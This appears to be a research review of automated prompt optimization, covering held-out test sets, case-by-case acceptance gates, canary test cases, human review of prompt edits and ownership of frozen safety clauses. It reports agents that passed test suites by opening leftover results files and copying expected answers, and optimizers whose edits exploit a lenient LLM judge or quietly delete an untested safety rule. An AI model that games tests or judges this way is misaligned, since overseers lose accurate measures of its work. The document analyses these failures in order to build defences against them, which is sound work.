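One of Wahi's repairs shows how hard it is to predict whether a prompt edit will work. Four test cases timed out because the prompt told the agent to read a reference file in an environment without tools. The Optimizer added an instruction below the original one, telling the agent not to call file tools if it had none, and two cases still timed out. When nearly the same instruction was placed above the original and explicitly given priority over it, all four cases passed. A reviewer would have had little reason to prefer one version to the other.

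Wahi describes two more weaknesses. The Teacher is an LLM judge, so it is probably lenient like other LLM judges, and it reads patches that another model wrote to win its approval. The Optimizer also keeps the Teacher's objections in its context while it revises, so a patch that passes on the third attempt may have improved only in ways that suit this Teacher.

The code checks can't answer some questions. The Teacher looks for memorized test material, such as stretches of about ten words copied from a training case, or a name that occurs in only one case. It also has to decide whether a specific rule belongs in the prompt. Wahi's test is whether the rule would still be correct if someone replaced every test case. "Kettles have a two-year guarantee" passes if it comes from the shop's terms of sale, but not if the Optimizer inferred it from three failed conversations. A reviewer who reads only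 the patch may not be able to tell where the rule came from.

Other systems let the LLM reviewer decide whether to accept an update. *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026) describes SkillPivot, in which a reviewer compares the old and new versions of an agent's instructions and rejects an update that deletes, weakens or contradicts a useful rule without justification. This gate could stop the deletion of a rule that no test covers, which PROCTOR's reruns can't do. But it depends on an LLM detecting what is missing from a text, and LLM judges did this poorly in the experiments by Fox and colleagues. A team could use both methods, with the reviewer checking for lost rules and the tests measuring behavior.

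### How much a small held-out set can show

Before it starts optimizing, PROCTOR runs the whole test suite once and sets aside a fixed set of about a fifth of the cases, with the same mix of passes and failures as the rest. The Critic, the Optimizer and the Teacher receive only the training cases. After each round, the Orchestrator reads only the pass rate from the held-out cases, and it logs a warning if the training pass rate has risen but the held-out one has not.

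On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi argues that gains this similar are unlikely to be a coincidence, and would defend a claim about generalization only for this suite. But the gains amount to nine more passes in training and two more in the held-out set. The held-out pass rate can change only in steps of 5.3 points, so the close match is partly luck. If an edit had no real effect and changed the results of just two held-out cases at random, both would improve a quarter of the time.

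The other held-out sets had four to eight cases, so one case was worth 12 to 25 points. If an edit made the agent fail 10% of the cases it used to pass, a held-out set of eight passing cases would show no failure 43% of the time. Seven of the ten suites had fewer than 20 cases, and Wahi skipped the held-out set for those.

Small sets are even weaker protection for clauses that rarely apply. If a clause matters in a fraction f of conversations, the chance that a random set of n conversations contains none of them is

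$$(1-f)^{n}$$

The table applies this to three held-out set sizes.

| Share of conversations where the clause matters | 8 cases | 19 cases | 300 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (the shop's refund rule) | 27% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 1% | 92% | 83% | 5% |
| 0.1% (the shop's electrical rule) | 99% | 98% | 74% |

The shop would need about 3,000 random conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one about an electrical fault. At the token rate of Wahi's largest suite, each test of a prompt would then use more than a billion tokens. A single failure would lower the pass rate by only 0.03 points, too little to notice in an average. Separate test cases for the rule, like those behind a CAPO budget, use far fewer tokens.

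A large set is also necessary for reliable decisions about the average itself. Acharya and colleagues calculate how many examples an optimizer needs if it re-scores every candidate on fresh examples in each round. Their search keeps a pool of W prompts and writes k new versions of each. The chance that the best prompt in the pool becomes worse by more than ε in a round, measured by its average score over all possible inputs, is at most δ if

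$$n\;\ge\;\frac{c}{\varepsilon^{2}}\,\ln\frac{W(1+k)}{\delta}$$

where c is 1 if each candidate has its own examples and 2 if they share them. The formula adds up the chances that each of the W(1 + k) candidates displaces a better prompt through a lucky score. With four prompts, three new versions of each and a 5% risk, ruling out a drop of 20 percentage points takes at least 145 examples, or 289 if the candidates share them. Ruling out a drop of 10 points takes 577 examples, and 5 points takes about 2,300.

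The formula covers the worst case, so fewer examples may often be enough. But SPLICE's batches of training examples ranged from 10 to 216, and only the largest would have met the requirement for a 20-point drop. SPLICE therefore scores each prompt once on a fixed validation set and stores the result. The leading prompt's stored score never falls, but a prompt that scored well by luck keeps its score.

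### How held-out results leak into the search

A held-out set also loses its value if its results guide the search. Suppose the shop uses the held-out pass rate to choose between 20 versions of the prompt. The winner will tend to be one that happens to suit those particular conversations or got lucky on them. This choice fits the prompt to the held-out conversations even though the optimizer never saw them.

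Acharya and colleagues measured this effect in one set of runs on SST-5, the movie-review task. The model that wrote the edits saw scores but no validation examples. Accuracy rose from 54.0% with the seed prompt to 59.9% on the validation set, which was used to decide which prompts to keep, but only from 56.2% to 56.3% on a separate test set.

Mathematical guarantees offer little help here because their error margins are wide. With 500 validation examples, the measured accuracy of a single prompt chosen in advance is within 6.1 points of its true value with 95% confidence. The margin grows to 10.3 points if it must cover about 1,000 prompts chosen in advance. But an optimizer chooses later prompts based on earlier scores, and the guarantee Acharya and colleagues proved for that case allows an error of more than 24 points after 50 rounds.

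Most optimizers do better than this worst case. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimized prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 points on test examples. Of the 12 runs that improved on validation, nine also improved on the test, and the other three each got one fewer test example right. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used only 24 validation tasks in its search, then compared prompts on 500 tasks covering topics the optimizer had never seen. The score on those 500 tasks rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on validation. The paper attributes the difference to choosing among prompts with few tasks and a noisy judge.

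A small set can also hide a real difference between two prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each solved 16 of 24 development examples, but one was 8.3 percentage points more accurate than the other on 120 held-out examples.

The same problem affects the prompts of LLM judges. Wahi tuned one judge's prompt on 15 codebases until its ratings matched the reference ratings exactly in 80% of cases. On all 54 codebases, the same prompt matched in only 51.9%. Part of the gap may come from the reference ratings themselves, because human experts rated the 15 codebases and a model rated the other 39.

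When held-out results have influenced selection or stopping, the usual remedy is a third set of cases that nobody uses until the search is over, as Wahi recommends in the follow-up paper. PROCTOR measures the held-out pass rate after every round but uses the training cases to decide which edits to keep, so it leaks less information from the held-out set than an optimizer that ranks prompts on that set every round.

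### Gates that compare case by case

PROCTOR keeps an edit if the average pass rate does not fall, so an edit can break old successes as long as it fixes at least as many failures. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how many old successes are lost under a similar rule. They tested SkillOpt, which edits an agent's instructions document and keeps any edit that raises the average validation score. On five benchmarks with four open models, the accepted edits broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the cases the agent had already solved, depending on the benchmark and model.

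SAGE replaces that rule with a comparison of the old and new versions on the same cases. A win is a case that only the new version solves, and a loss is one that only the old version solves. With w wins and ℓ losses, an edit must meet three conditions:

1. The weighted gain w − λℓ is positive, where λ is at least 1 and sets how much worse it is to break a case than to fix one.
2. The wins are unlikely to be luck.
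3. The losses are no more than a set share of the cases that the old version solved.

For the second condition, SAGE calculates the probability of at least w wins among the w + ℓ changed cases if the edit only broke even:

$$p=\sum_{j=w}^{w+\ell}\binom{w+\ell}{j}\,q^{\,j}(1-q)^{\,w+\ell-j},\qquad q=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, q is one half. Five wins and three losses give p = 0.36, so SAGE rejects the edit even though its average rose. Eight wins and no losses give p = 0.004, or 0.04 if a loss counts double. PROCTOR's rule also accepts ties, so it would keep an edit that changed eight cases at random about 64% of the time.

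The share of solved cases that an edit breaks needs its own limit. In the shop's earlier example, an edit fixes 24 conversations and breaks 12 of the 120 the assistant had solved. With λ = 1, p is 0.03, so the edit would pass an ordinary 5% threshold. It fails only if the shop limits losses to less than 10% of the solved cases or counts each loss double.

With the same optimizer and number of proposed edits, SAGE broke fewer solved cases than the usual rule in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and tied in the other. It had the highest final score in all 20 and scored an average of 8.7 points more than SkillOpt. Comparing case by case accounted for 6.2 of these points, and the statistical test for the remaining 2.5.

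The test covers one comparison at a time, though, and SAGE reuses the same validation cases in every round. If 20 worthless edits each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 64%. SAGE also handles only cases that the agent either passes or fails.

*GRASP* (2026) tests each edit on a balanced mix of cases that the agent previously failed and cases it previously passed. An edit must fix more cases than it breaks, and the number it breaks must stay within a fixed limit. If the best edit breaks any cases, a model tries to narrow the new rule or add an exception, and the revision replaces that edit only if it scores higher.

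### Test cases that nobody should pass

All these gates fail if an agent can get the right answers without doing the work. Wahi discovered this problem when some early runs passed all 47 cases in the contract suite, including one whose expected answer was a mistake. That case required the agent to report the period in a standard opening clause as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract leads to that answer, so an agent that did the work could pass at most 46 cases.

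The agents in those runs had file tools, and their working folders still contained results from earlier tests. When a task seemed ambiguous, an agent listed the folder, opened a results file and copied the expected answer. With the tools and old files removed, the same agent passed 68.1% of the cases. On five other suites, runs with access to old results also reached 100%, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% in a clean environment. PROCTOR's rule for keeping edits would have accepted any edit in these conditions, because every version of the prompt would have tied at 100%.

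Wahi now plants one impossible case, called a canary, in each suite. A perfect score triggers a search for leaked answers before PROCTOR accepts any result. Writing one case takes almost no effort, and it can expose leaks nobody anticipated. But the canary can miss an agent that copied only some of the answers, and a badly written canary or a scoring bug could cause a false alarm. The follow-up paper therefore treats passing the canary as a reason to investigate, not as proof of cheating.

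It also advises keeping canaries out of the main score. This is especially important during optimization, because if the Critic received the failed canary as an ordinary failure, the Optimizer might add a rule about reporting periods to the prompt.

### What passes every gate

A canary wouldn't catch the shop's refund edit, because the assistant isn't copying any answers. The statistical test wouldn't catch it either, because the edit turns 24 refund conversations from unsolved to solved and breaks none, which makes the gain look highly significant (p ≈ 0.00000006). A held-out set would confirm the gain, because the same judge grades its conversations and makes the same mistake.

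In the follow-up paper, Wahi distinguishes two kinds of independent evidence. New test cases can show that a prompt has memorized the old ones, and a different judge can show that a prompt exploits the first judge's habits. Held-out sets usually provide only new cases. A panel of judges helps if their mistakes differ, but they may share a preference, for example for long answers or familiar phrases. If every judge checked only whether the customer's problem had been solved, all of them might approve of the refund promises. For a similar reason, a larger held-out set would not have saved POLICY-1 in the stress test.

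New cases from the same source also resemble the old ones. Fu and colleagues point out that a prompt can do well on held-out examples from the training source and still get worse on harder or slightly different tasks. The deep-research study partly guarded against this by testing on new topics. The shop could similarly test on conversations from a later season or about a new product line.

Gates also don't protect rules that no test case covers. Suppose the Optimizer proposes deleting the electrical rule to shorten the prompt, and no test conversation involves a fault. The deletion is a single edit that leaves the output format alone, and the Teacher's rubric rewards concise text. The pass rate doesn't change, so PROCTOR keeps the edit. SAGE would reject it because it produces no wins. But if the same patch also added a useful instruction about delivery times, the wins from that instruction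 would lead SAGE to accept both changes. PROCTOR allows two instruction edits per patch, and GEPA rewrites the whole prompt at once, so a deletion can easily be combined with an improvement.

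## What can human reviewers catch, and when should they change the original instruction?

The edit that lets the appliance shop's assistant promise refunds passes every automatic check, because the judge that rewards it also grades the held-out conversations. The manager of the refunds team would reject it immediately. People can compare an edit with the intent of the task, including what nobody wrote down, but only if they see the edit in a form they can evaluate.

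### What a reviewer has to work with

A reviewer may have the evolved prompt, a list of its differences from the seed, test scores from before and after, and a stated reason for each edit. The table shows what a reviewer would learn from the first three about two edits to the shop's prompt and about the sabotaged math prompt from the GEPA experiments, which contained trivia about honey and the Nile.

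| Edit | New prompt on its own | List of changes | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant may promise a refund after looking up the order | Wrong to anyone who knows the refund policy | Wrong to anyone who knows the refund policy | Rises |
| The electrical rule disappears | Nothing to see | A deleted line | Unchanged |
| Trivia about honey and the Nile | Odd but apparently harmless | Odd but apparently harmless | Collapses |

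A reviewer would stop the two edits to the shop's prompt by reading them. Only testing would expose the trivia, because a reviewer can read what a prompt asks for but not how a model will behave with it.

The stated reason for an edit can reveal a fault outside the prompt. If the reason noted for the refund edit is that the judge marked handovers as failures, the reviewer learns that the judge needs correcting.

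The list of changes is useful to reviewers only while it is short. GEPA can rewrite the whole prompt in one round, which makes the list about as long as the prompt. Some newer systems keep each edit small and attach evidence to it.

### Edits tied to a failed check

Sundar and Morabia (2026), in *Hierarchical Online Prompt Mutation with Dual-Loop Feedback for Guardrailed Evidence Document Generation*, describe a system at the online marketplace eBay. It writes documents that summarize the evidence in disputes between buyers and sellers, and it changes its own prompts as it goes:

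1. A router picks one of several prompts for the case. It favors prompts that have done well but keeps trying others.
2. The model writes the document. Ordinary code and an automated judge then check it, for example for confusion between buyer and seller.
3. People review the flagged documents and a sample of the rest. They rate each one from 1 to 5, can tick specific problems and can write comments.
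4. If a check fails, a fixed lookup table gives the kind of instruction responsible. There are nine kinds, such as handling of names and amounts, or safety and tone.
5. The system patches only that part of the prompt, checks the result against its format and policy rules, and lets the router try the new version.
6. One record stores the case, the prompt version, the check results, the reviewer's verdict and the patch.

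A reviewer can therefore trace a line of the prompt back to the failure that led to it. Sundar and Morabia compared seven variants, including the four in the table, on the same 600 disputes.

| Variant | Disputes won | Positive reviews | Passed automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 34.7% | 32.3% | 68.7% |
| Feedback from the automated judge only | 41.3% | 73.2% | 76.5% |
| Feedback from people only | 42.2% | 81.0% | 79.0% |
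| Both kinds of feedback | 45.7% | 96.7% | 78.8% |

Adding human feedback to the automated judge raised the win rate by 4.3 percentage points (p = 0.002). The share of disputed money won rose from 22.3% with the fixed prompt to 41.4% with feedback from both the judge and humans. Reviewers seem to convey much of what they know in written comments. In a separate set of 770 reviews, about 75% included written detail, while only 10% had a ticked problem.

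The win rates call for some caution. Sundar and Morabia describe them as observed rather than simulated, but a marketplace normally decides a dispute once, so it is unclear how the same 600 disputes could have seven outcomes each. They also note that the comparison was not a randomized trial on live cases.

Reviewers in this system read documents rather than prompts, so they can catch only the faults that appear in the output they read. Of the 770 reviews, about 753 concerned items that differed from their description and only five concerned items that never arrived. If a patch damaged the instructions for items that never arrived, reviewers probably wouldn't notice for a long time.

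Human approval is also part of the score that guides the changes, so the system can learn to please its reviewers. With both kinds of feedback, 96.7% of reviews were positive, although 21.2% of documents failed an automatic check. If both figures cover the same documents, reviewers approved at least 17.9% of documents despite a failed check, though some of those failures may be trivial. Still, positive reviews tripled while the win rate rose by about a third, so approval overstated the improvement.

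### One local edit at a time

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEPO*, present an optimizer that keeps a record of what every edit did. It is unrelated to SePO, the similarly named optimizer that rewrites its own instructions. In SEPO, a prompt is an outline of numbered steps with rules under each step, and a round works like this:

1. A model call names one place to change and explains the failure behind it. The place is usually a single step, but the call can also ask for a new outline.
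2. Another model call writes the revised prompt.
3. Ordinary code compares the old and new versions and labels every change.
4. SEPO first tries the new prompt on a few training examples. If it does better there than its predecessor, SEPO runs the remaining examples and records which ones the edit newly fixed and which it broke.
5. If the search later builds on this version, the model calls receive the record, including examples that the last edit broke.

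The model call in step 2 returns the whole prompt, so it can alter lines it was not supposed to change. The labels from step 3 show a reviewer the actual changes as well as the intended ones.

The list of fixed examples could be more useful to the shop than any score. For the refund edit, it would contain 24 conversations, all about refunds. A staff member who opened two or three would see the assistant promising money.

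The record doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. On 14 tasks, SEPO averaged 61.9% with one small open model and 73.3% with another, compared with 58.8% and 71.1% for GEPA. Its prompts were also less than a fifth as long as GEPA's, which makes them easier to review.

But the record covers only the training examples, so it would not show the loss of a rule that none of them tests. If a version did better on the first few examples, SEPO can also keep it in its pool just because it is shorter than its predecessor. Reviewers would still have to check deletions separately.

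### Approval of every change

Hermes, an open-source agent from the AI company Nous Research, stores what it learns in "skills", which are instruction documents for particular kinds of task. A companion project, Hermes Agent Self-Evolution, uses GEPA to optimize those skills. The project's stated safeguards include a check that an optimized skill keeps its original purpose, and human approval of every change.

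The project's description includes the check on meaning, but whether the check exists in code is unconfirmed. Theorydelta's unsigned code review, *Hermes Agent’s self-improvement narrative is not supported by the current codebase* (2026), found at the end of May that Nous Research had shipped only the first of five planned phases and had last changed the repository on March 29. The review does not mention the check, but it describes a discussion thread in which outside contributors asked how to tell which version of a skill had produced which output, and no maintainer had answered.

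The main Hermes agent has looser rules. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the agent by default creates and changes skills without asking, including in a background review after a conversation turn. A user can turn on an approval gate, which holds each change until the user accepts or rejects it. The user sees a one-line summary and can open the full list of changes, but messaging apps truncate long lists, and a single command can approve all pending changes.

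Nous Research's *Curator* documentation page says that the background review can rewrite skills that a person wrote by hand. It can also rewrite skills that the user has "pinned", because pinning prevents only deletion. A user who wants to control the wording of a pinned skill has to turn on the approval gate.

Hermes logs the text before and after each change, and the user can undo a single edit later. For an ordinary edit, the log entry doesn't include a reason, though it may link to the conversation that triggered the edit. The agent makes the change even if logging fails, and Hermes can drop the oldest entries once the log exceeds five megabytes. The log helps a user who already suspects a problem, but it doesn't prompt anyone to review the changes.

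### How good is the evidence that review works?

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how many lost rules or unwanted aims people find when they read optimized prompts, or how carefully they read long machine-written changes to a prompt. The direct evidence comes from individual incidents, such as the human audit that exposed PROCTOR's missing rubric.

Language models have reviewed some prompt edits, but they have approved harmful ones, and they are poor at noticing omissions. People may share that weakness, but a file-comparison program can show them the deleted lines so they don't have to rely on memory.

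The eBay results are the best sign that people catch things an automated judge misses, though they concern reviews of output rather than prompts. Evidence about people editing prompts comes from the instruction files that programmers keep for coding agents.

### Instructions that nobody dares to delete

Many software projects contain a file, often called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, with standing instructions for coding agents, which are AI programs that write and change software. Both people and agents edit these files. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, traced 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 projects.

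The number of instructions in a file rose by 226% over its lifetime. Two-thirds of deleted instructions disappeared in mass rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through their first rewrite, the number of instructions fell by 73% and then grew faster than before. Outside these rewrites, instructions became less likely to be deleted as they aged. Chakrabarti estimates that about three-quarters of instructions would never be deleted individually.

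Chakrabarti's explanation is that maintainers forget why an instruction is there, and without the reason it is hard to tell whether deleting it is safe. Testing each instruction separately is not enough, because two instructions may cover for each other. If the shop deletes "Never promise a refund", the assistant may still behave well because of "Pass refund requests to the refunds team", and the reverse may also be true. Deleting both could be a disaster. A complete test would have to try every combination of instructions, so a prompt with n instructions needs

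$$2^{n}$$

tests. That is 32 for the shop's five lines, but about 550 billion for 39 instructions, the number in the median file.

The explanation fits the data better than the alternatives Chakrabarti tested. For example, if old instructions mostly went out of date and people noticed, the chance of deletion would rise with age. Authors also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which makes sense if they remember the reasons. This matters because most files depend heavily on one person. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026), the top author's average share of a file was between 0.885 and 0.962, depending on the type of file. But the histories can't prove that forgetting is the cause.

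### Writing down the reasons

Only 0.9% of the instructions in Chakrabarti's collection had a recorded reason, so Chakrabarti tested in an experiment whether recording reasons would help. It used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions whose fulfillment a program can check:

1. Chakrabarti hid the instructions and kept the checks.
2. A language model in the role of maintainer received a vague description of the task and reports of failed checks. It had to reconstruct the instructions over many rounds.
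3. In one version, the maintainer could attach a comment to each instruction, giving the failure behind it, a guess at the cause and what had happened since. Later maintainers could read the comments, but the model that performed the task could not.

After 51 rounds, prompts without comments were 211% larger than the hidden instructions, and prompts with comments were 1.4% larger. Both kinds of prompt met 44.0% of the hidden requirements, while the hidden instructions met 85.6%. Comments therefore kept the prompts short but did not help the maintainers discover what the user wanted.

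In a shorter run, comments taken from unrelated tasks also kept the prompts short, but compliance fell by 5.1 percentage points, presumably because maintainers deleted instructions that were still needed. Replacing the structured comments with free-form notes removed almost all of the benefit.

A stronger model did not solve the problem by itself. Without comments, prompts maintained by Claude Haiku 4.5 ended up 1.7 times as large as the hidden instructions, and those maintained by the more capable Claude Opus 5 were 6.7 times as large.

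One of the published comments shows how knowing the reason for an instruction helps a reviewer. The instruction is to put exactly three blank lines between paragraphs, which looks like a firm requirement. According to the comment, the paragraph check had failed with two blank lines and the maintainer was now trying three. A reviewer can then see that the number is a guess and remove it.

Chakrabarti also tried the method on 11 real projects whose maintainers had drastically rewritten their files. A model reconstructed the missing reasons from each project's history, and another model used those reasons to prune the old file. LLM judges then checked how often an agent met the requirements in each case.

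| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the project's own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without reasons | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with reconstructed reasons | 92.4 | 44.2% |

The projects' own rewrites made the files much shorter but lowered compliance, so the people and agents who wrote them had evidently deleted instructions that still mattered. The model without reasons lowered compliance by as much while removing only 6% of the text. The model with reasons did better than both, but it beat the original file by only 2.1 points, and 11 projects are a small sample.

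Recorded reasons also make it easier to delete the wrong thing. In 2.6% of the test tasks, a maintainer with comments deleted a requirement it had learned earlier, which left the prompt empty. Chakrabarti therefore recommends that a person take part in deletions and that teams exclude safety-relevant instructions from automatic pruning. These comments record failures, but a good safety rule may never have a failure to record. For the shop's electrical rule, someone would have to write down the danger it guards against.

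By contrast, the Hermes documentation recommends explaining why a rule exists in one clause and leaving out the incident behind it. This keeps skills short, but a later reviewer may need to know about the incident. Chakrabarti's comments avoid this trade-off because the model that performs the task never reads them.

### When the seed is at fault

Reviewers usually judge the evolved prompt against the seed, but the seed can be wrong too, as the shop's electrical rule is about smoking appliances, or become wrong without anyone editing it.

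*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) explains how this happens with coding agents. A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" is phrased as a command, but it describes the code as it was when someone wrote the line. If the programmers later switch to another method, the line becomes false but still reads as a command. The agent software gives it more authority. Claude Code, for example, tells the model that the file's contents override default behavior and must be followed exactly. The model sees the current code only when the agent opens a file.

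The shop's prompt has the same weakness. If the shop replaces the program that reads the status lines, the assistant will keep writing them even though the program they were meant for is gone. Nothing would lead an optimizer to remove the instruction to write them, and it couldn't if the team had frozen that instruction.

A seed can also suit an older model, as Nubank found when it switched to GPT-5. SEPO produced a rule that may become outdated in the same way. Its prompt for sorting words tells the model never to re-read the sorted list, because checking sets off "hallucination loops on this worker", meaning the small model that did the sorting. A reviewer who knew only the rule might delete it as bad advice or leave it in place for years. Because the prompt includes the reason, the reviewer knows to test the rule again when a stronger model replaces the small one.

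*What Prompts Don't Say* reports that models often meet unstated requirements. A reviewer who notices a missing requirement should therefore always add test cases for it, but add a sentence to the prompt only if the model fails them. Rerunning the tests on a new model will show whether it needs the sentence.

### Who may change a frozen clause

None of the studies tested a procedure for amending frozen text, but their results suggest that the optimizer should not be able to amend it and that a higher score should not count as a reason to do so. In the stress test by Acharya and colleagues, breaking the clause raised the score.

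The person who answers for the consequences should decide, and that will often not be the engineer running the optimizer. In the shop, the responsibilities might look like this.

| Clause | Who decides | What would justify a change |
|---|---|---|
| Refund rule | Manager of the refunds team | A new policy on who may grant refunds |
| Electrical rule | Person responsible for product safety | Conversations in which the rule led to a dangerous answer |
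| Status line | Engineer who maintains the sorting program | A change in what that program reads |

The optimizer can still help by collecting evidence. If its critiques repeatedly attribute failures to the same frozen clause, the system can pass those conversations to the clause's owner. For the refund rule, the owner would find that the assistant had handed customers over correctly, and would ask for a better judge. For the electrical rule, the owner might find that the assistant had only referred a customer with a smoking toaster to a technician.

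An amendment to the electrical rule could then go through these steps:

1. The owner writes the new wording, which allows the assistant to tell customers to unplug an appliance that smokes or sparks. The owner also records the reason for the exception and for the ban that remains.
2. The team tests the old and new wording on conversations where the exception applies and on ordinary faults where the ban still holds. The tests use the complete prompt and the model now in service, because text elsewhere can change how a model follows a clause.
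3. The team replaces the clause in the seed and freezes it again. It also updates the test cases, which would otherwise count the new behavior as a violation.
4. The optimizer starts again from the new seed, since earlier edits may contradict the amended clause.

It takes 59 ordinary faults without a forbidden answer to show, at 95% confidence, that violations of a safety rule are rarer than one in twenty, and 299 to show that they are rarer than one in a hundred.

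Restoring an earlier version of a clause can follow a simpler procedure. Any engineer who sees the assistant give dangerous advice should be able to restore the previous wording immediately and ask the owner afterwards. This is easy if the system stores the text before each edit, as Hermes does.

Some frozen clauses will have no known owner and no recorded reason. The team can search the edit history, as Chakrabarti's model did, and ask the people who wrote the prompt. If nobody can explain a clause that may concern safety, the team should keep it for now and test it whenever the model changes. If the clause only affects style, the team can reasonably delete it, save the old text and watch for complaints.
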